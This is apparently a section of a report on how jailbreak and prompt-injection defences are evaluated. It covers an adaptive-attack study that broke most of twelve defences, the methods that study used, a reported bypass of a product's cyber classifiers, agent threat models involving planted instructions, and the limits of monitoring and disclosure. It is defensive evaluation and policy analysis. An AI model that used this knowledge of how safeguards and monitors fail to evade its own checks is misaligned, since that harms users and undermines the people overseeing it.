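Researchers can learn more about a particular defence by attacking it in isolation. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did this in October 2025 with twelve published defences. They chose among four kinds of attack for each one:

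- an optimisation that uses the model's weights to choose better text;
- an attacking model that learns from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning;
- an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts;
- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks: Circuit Breakers, a form of extra safety training, and the optimised string that Zhou and colleagues developed. The other ten target prompt injection.

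| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (jailbreaks) | Adds text that encourages refusal | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on adversarial examples | 100% |
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Every case tested |
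| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on adversarial examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter hostile text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |

The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

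The human participants beat all 40 of their challenges, which covered a range of defences, models and tasks. On a selected subset, they succeeded in every scenario, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people and counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. Still, the automated search failed in almost a third of the scenarios that at least one person broke.

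Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with generous resources. Their search attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a commercial product would normally hide. Their reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, or 160 attempts, and some of its success must come from repeated attempts. They say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. AISI's figures, in hours, do measure difficulty, and a defence that can always be broken eventually may still be worth having if breaking it takes a skilled attacker a day.

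The filters were also mostly small classifiers, much less capable than the systems around the leading commercial models. The 90% figures therefore can't be applied to those systems, although AISI's record shows that determined experts have broken them too.

### How a defence can seem to transfer

These results affect the interpretation of almost every cross-model experiment described earlier. In the notation used throughout, let A be the set of attacks that an opponent with given resources could find. The success rate that matters against this opponent is

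ASR\*(m, c, d) = max over a in A of ASR(m, a, c, d)

Testing with a fixed attack a₀ from this set gives only a lower limit on ASR\*. Suppose a tester replays a₀ against a defence and measures a residual ASR of 5% on one model and 6% on another. The defence would appear to transfer almost perfectly whether an adaptive attacker could reach 95% on both models or 95% on one and 20% on the other.

Both figures might be low because a₀ is older than the defence and the defence detects its wording. In that case, a₀ would fail on every model the defence protects, and testing ten more models would produce ten more low figures without testing the defence any harder.

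The optimised string had seemed to transfer from Llama 2 to other models. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked prompt-based defences such as this one, they found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. The protection that transferred may therefore have been mostly limited to certain known attacks.

Adaptive attacks sometimes reveal a difference between two models instead of making them look equally weak. The self-reminder that Bayoumi and colleagues tested seemed to help Qwen and Llama about equally until a persistent attacker exposed a large difference between them.

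Nasr and colleagues didn't attack each defence on a range of models, so their study doesn't measure transfer. It shows that the usual evidence for transfer can't support claims about how defences perform against a capable attacker. That evidence still helps predict what will happen when people copy jailbreaks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against such unsophisticated attacks.

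### One model behind several products

Developers now sell the same model, or closely related models, with different safeguards. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards.

| Version | Who can use it | Safeguards on sensitive subjects |
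|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The general public | Classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards |
| Biology access (planned at launch) | A small number of life scientists | Anthropic removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones |

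The published jailbreak tests were run on Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These results provide almost no evidence of how Mythos 5 would respond to the same requests, because Anthropic has lifted the tested safeguards for that model.

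Anthropic made the opposite inference about the model's own conduct, assessing Mythos 5 for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and expecting Fable 5 to be similar because the weights are the same. This is more reasonable, since the assessment concerned the model itself, but some of the model's good behaviour depends on its instructions. In the system card for the two products, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that uses its own system prompt with the same model presumably doesn't get that fix.

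Fable 5's safeguards also changed within weeks of launch. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both products on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Like other replay tests, the 99% figure covers a known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones.

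Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models is fair. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned on 1 July, so their result applies to the strengthened version, not the earlier one covered by the bug bounty Anthropic reported in June.

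OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It lists new activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal state and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. A customer who switches to Luna to save money may therefore lose a layer of protection along with some capability.

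The system card's main jailbreak test uses multi-turn attacks from OpenAI's internal red-teaming, but runs them on the models without the full set of production safeguards. It measures how well a model refuses by itself, whereas an attacker on ChatGPT would face the full set. OpenAI later reported that Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, Astra, and credited new training for the improvement. Sol's 59% is not directly comparable with its clean result on the leaderboard, because the attacks were different and the figure probably leaves out the classifiers that protect Sol in use.

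In August OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses security researchers' requests far less often, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's hacking capability at the same level as Sol's.

Safeguards can now differ even between users of the same product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A red-teamer whose account has been flagged for repeated attacks could therefore face stricter refusals than an attacker with a new account.

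## Whether each deployment needs its own threat model and repeated tests

Strictly, a test result applies only to the model, configuration and attacker tested. Nobody can test every combination, so people disagree about which tests are worth running and who should run them. Some want every deployment tested, while others would rely on shared benchmarks, predictions from a few prompts, or the safeguards developers build for their most capable systems.

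### Testing every deployment

In their widely discussed *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no clear meaning until someone specifies the context in which the model will be used. They give the example of a phishing email, whose text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm lies in a linked web page or attachment that the model never sees. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails.

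This is only indirect support for testing each deployment for jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse that needs no jailbreak, and they call jailbreaks "potentially fixable". They want most defences to sit outside the model, as email scanners do, and they want red teams to give early warning of what attackers can do with AI. A jailbreak test on each product would miss their phishing example, because nothing in the request looks harmful.

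Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material.

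People who evaluate safeguards have argued more directly for testing each deployment. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, "not once per model", because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and for different customer groups. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

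Other industries already assess safety for specific conditions of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. But work on the most capable language models has mostly looked at dangers that don't depend on any one application.

### Sharing benchmarks

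A small company may have nobody who can write jailbreaks or check a judge against human ratings. With a shared benchmark, it does not have to do that work alone. Maple and colleagues present the MLCommons benchmark as evidence for deployment decisions, risk management and regulation, and say its results must be reproducible and defensible for those uses. MLCommons' related test of ordinary safety has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, far more than most deployers could write.

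The usual objection is that a good score gives false assurance. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates evaluations of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on what people can do, because each can support different conclusions. A deployer who treats a model's score as an evaluation of a product confuses the first two. The MLCommons jailbreak test sends single text messages to open-weight systems without tools, so it provides little evidence about, for example, a closed model that browses the web.

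A developer could also raise a system's safety score by training it to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading such scores alongside capability measures.

Benchmarks are better for ruling out models than for approving products. If a model often fails to resist well-known attacks, a deployer has reason to choose another model or add a guard, even without a detailed threat model. Shared benchmarks are compatible with reporting results for each major configuration, and the GovAI report calls for both.

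### Predicting from a few prompts

Helm and colleagues propose that an evaluator first predict each new model's vulnerability from a few prompts. The models that look vulnerable would then get a defence borrowed from a similar model. Using ten prompts instead of 2,622 reduces the number of prompts by 99.6%.

A company that runs one model with four system prompts, with reasoning on or off, in three languages has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on roughly 1.5 million queries, or about $0.0007 each, which gives a rough idea of what testing would cost.

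| Plan | Queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts for each configuration | 240 | $0.16 |
| Full test of six configurations, ten prompts for each of the other 18 | 15,912 | $11 |
| Full test of all 24 | 62,928 | $42 |
| Full test of all 24, with ten attempts at each prompt | 629,280 | $420 |

The company would probably pay more than this, because Helm and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens and many of their models were small. But even at a hundred times the price, fully testing all 24 would cost about $4,200. So for a fixed set of prompts, the number of queries is a weak reason not to test, except perhaps for a very small company.

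Skilled work costs much more. Somebody has to translate the prompts, check that the judge works in all three languages, and attack the product by hand. At seven hours per configuration, about what AISI needed for one well-defended system, an expert would take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. Many attacks would carry over between configurations, so the total should be lower, but some of the work would have to be repeated after every important change.

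### What the cheap screen would miss

Ten prompts can't cover the eleven kinds of harm in Helm and colleagues' test. If one kind makes up a tenth of the prompts, a random sample of ten will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A configuration whose defences always failed on self-harm prompts but never on others could easily pass a ten-prompt test.

The prediction also needs configurations with known results to compare against, and a company that has not tested any yet has none. Under the second plan in the table, the company therefore tests six of the 24 configurations in full, although six may be too few. Helm and colleagues varied only the system prompt in their experiment with a single model, and the screen was less accurate there than between models. Its accuracy when the language or reasoning mode changes is unknown.

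The more serious problem is that the screen estimates how a configuration would do on a fixed set of single messages, so even a perfect prediction would miss everything that the full test misses. In Conley and Chang's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning made far more difference to attacks over several turns than to single messages. A screen built on single messages might rate the two reasoning modes as similar and give the company no reason to look further.

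Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not capture attacks that build up over a conversation. A company could check for this by having a persistent attacker try a few configurations that the screen rated safe as well as those it rated risky. If the attacker broke the "safe" ones just as quickly, the company would know not to rely on the screen. Nobody seems to have published such a check. Until somebody does, the screen is better used to decide which configurations to test first than to rule any out.

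### Concentrating on developers

Some people think most of the effort should go into the few companies that build the most capable models, because these companies can retrain the model, update its classifiers and watch for attacks across all their customers. Hardly any deployer could do what Anthropic did in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, when it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards.

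The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. The experts who led drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, because it deals with risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. AISI's judgement that robustness depends mostly on developers' effort also supports this position.

A good argument against asking every deployer to test its own product is that some deployers may lack the skill. A deployer who doesn't know how to attack a model may run a weak test, find nothing and conclude that the product is secure, which could be worse than not testing. People who want every deployment tested can reply that deployers could hire specialists, or that developers could test a few typical configurations on their customers' behalf. Both options cost money, and a small deployer may not be able to tell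 a good specialist from a bad one.

Developers don't know what every product is for, and they protect most heavily against the harms that worry them most. One model that AISI tested had a safeguard that covered only a narrow set of biological requests, which would do little for a deployer mainly worried about some other harm. Deployers who run an open-weight model themselves get no monitoring from the developer.

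Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a developer may prefer not to look hard for misuse it can't prevent, because it might then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks. They recommend that third parties lead this kind of red-teaming. This concern applies less to jailbreaks, which a developer can often fix once it knows about them.

### One model, two threat models

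Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot and a software company runs a coding agent, both on the same closed model. Their threat models might look like this.

| | Medical chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse it | A patient in crisis, or somebody posing as a clinician | A criminal with an account, or an outsider who plants instructions in code the agent will read |
| What they want | Lethal doses, or ways to obtain controlled drugs | Malware, or access to somebody else's system |
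| What they control | Their own messages, perhaps over a long conversation | Messages, files and the results of tools |
| Where the harm appears | In the answer | In an action, such as running or uploading code |
| Harmless requests at risk of refusal | A carer asks how much morphine is safe | A programmer asks for help with a known security flaw |
| Suitable test | Long conversations in the patients' languages, scored by clinicians | Whole tasks in a sealed copy of the system, scored on what the agent did |

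The planted instructions are technically prompt injection, but the company still has to defend against them. The patient in crisis is an unusual attacker, with no special skill and no wish to harm anyone else, so standard tests of resistance to clever prompts may have little relevance to that conversation. If the model were Claude Fable 5, a hospital that wrote its own system prompt might also lack Anthropic's fixes for conversations about suicide, and would have to run its own tests for the problems those fixes address.

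Even "coding agent" may be too broad a category for a single threat model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four groups, which are prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign (such as debugging). Penetration testing, in which a company hires somebody to break into its systems, counts as high-risk dual use because only the person's identity and authorisation separate it from a crime. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. This would barely affect an agent that maintains websites, but it would make an agent that a security firm uses for authorised attacks nearly useless. The security firm needs different safeguards, such as checks on who is using the agent and which systems it may access, and its tests have to cover those safeguards.

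Some threats are common to both products. For example, neither should help anyone make a nerve agent, and the developer is much better placed than the hospital or the software company to prevent it. Both deployers could reasonably rely on the developer's tests for this threat, provided they haven't switched off or bypassed the safeguards the developer tested.

### What official guidance asks for

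The UK AI Security Institute sets out five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which it addresses to developers of the most capable systems:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards planned for the deployed system, including limits on who can use it and measures to keep the safeguards working over time.
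3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were once good enough.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

These steps are recommendations. They include a threat model and repeated tests, but they don't insist on testing the system as deployed, since developers can red-team the safeguards together or one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that separate tests made a combination look safer than it was, so a developer that tests only the components should probably allow for this overestimate.

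The EU code has more detailed rules on retesting. Companies that sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking, given how they release the model. They must assess the risks in full before putting a model on the market, and again if they have reason to think their original justification no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, and a serious incident. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. Companies must also update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

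The chapter is less strict about testing in context. Signatories recognise that their assessments should include the surrounding software and system design, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable, because they can affect how well safeguards work. But the chapter applies to providers of models, not to finished AI systems, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to test a chatbot it builds on another company's model. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems may cover some medical products, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives new starting dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

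Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the EU's AI Office has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require companies to reduce risks.

US guidance is less developed. NIST's AI 800-1 covers the misuse of powerful general-purpose models but creates no legal duty to test. CDT and Data & Society (2024) were among the groups that commented on the initial public draft. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, MIRI welcomed the draft but cautioned that evaluations may create a false sense of security, because AI systems and the threats they pose are still poorly understood.

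### How a safety case uses the tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to the harm. A red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each member takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. The result is an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. The next step is to find how this delay changes the chance of success:

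p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given amount of time, and Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day on an unprotected model. Suppose somebody needs 60 requests and makes two a day. Without safeguards, this person reaches, say, a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days, the same 10% chance comes only after 80 days, and many people will have given up by then. The yearly risk is

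risk = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

Unlike an attack success rate, this calculation gives developers a result they can compare with a threshold when deciding whether to deploy. It also shows where a change of configuration matters, because it assumes that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones. If a product leaves out a filter, E(r) shrinks, and the developer's estimate no longer applies to that product.

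Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after launch and correct any problem within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to carry out such an attack. They accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such fast harms as an open problem. The method therefore seems better suited to the risk of a slow biological project than to that of a coding agent that could damage a system in an afternoon.

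They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, because red-teaming can't determine either. The estimates may be more reliable for comparing two configurations than for deciding whether either is safe, since both estimates rely on many of the same guesses.

### When to test again

A deployer can't repeat every test after every change. The EU chapter sensibly suggests running light automated tests at set points, followed by a fuller assessment if they reveal a problem. It also lets companies keep earlier results that still apply. The triggers for retesting below combine those in the chapter with changes that affected results in the experiments described earlier.

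| What has changed | What to test first |
|---|---|
| The model's version, fine-tuning or numerical precision | Known attacks and harmless requests, then fresh attacks on the new version |
| The system prompt or reasoning mode | The same attacks before and after, including some over several turns |
| The tools or data sources | Harmful actions, and instructions hidden in what the tools return |
| The languages, users or subject matter | The guard's misses and false alarms on the new material |
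| A filter, its threshold or the provider's own safeguards | Recent jailbreaks and a sample of ordinary traffic |
| The threat: a new public jailbreak, an incident or a sudden rise in blocked requests | The new technique and reworded versions of it, on the live product |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows, for six months | A small sample of everything, with some new attacks |

Deployers can easily overlook a change in the provider's safeguards because they do nothing to cause it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, presumably affected coding agents whose owners hadn't changed their own code. The six-month interval between tests is borrowed from the EU's reporting rule and has no experimental basis. A product that faces skilled attackers should probably be retested more often.

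### Monitoring

Monitoring real use can fill some of the gaps that scheduled tests leave. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to make a model refuse it at the time. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model usually has to judge each request as it comes.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this harms its relations with customers. Monitoring also can't replace attacks by testers, because a jailbreak that fools the monitor triggers no alert. A fall in alerts could mean that fewer people are attacking or that attackers have found a better method.

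### Bounties and disclosure

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find and report jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty could serve as the continuing evaluation in a safety case if it matches the original test closely enough for the results to be comparable. The developer in their hypothetical example also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

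In practice, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026). For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Barton-Cooper says that he emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

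Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both find or report jailbreaks in their work and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the restrictions they quote are in the companies' own terms.

Those restrictions matter particularly for transfer, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models may not be free to tell the second company after reporting it to the first. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but it is more open. Anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same technique to other developers, and publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic. The EU chapter also offers some protection, because signatories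 that give independent evaluators access normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

Developers also have to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and find. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak makes a model identify the software flaw Log4Shell. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Conversely, a jailbreak that seemed harmless may become serious once the deployer gives the model new tools, even if the wording of the attack stays the same.

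Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected developer at once. Software security has had a similar coordination centre, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but developers must choose to take part. Under the clearinghouse plan, companies that build products on an affected model might hear of a jailbreak only after the developer had fixed it. That delay keeps the technique from spreading, but a deployer who could have added a filter or switched off a tool in the meantime wouldn't know to do so.
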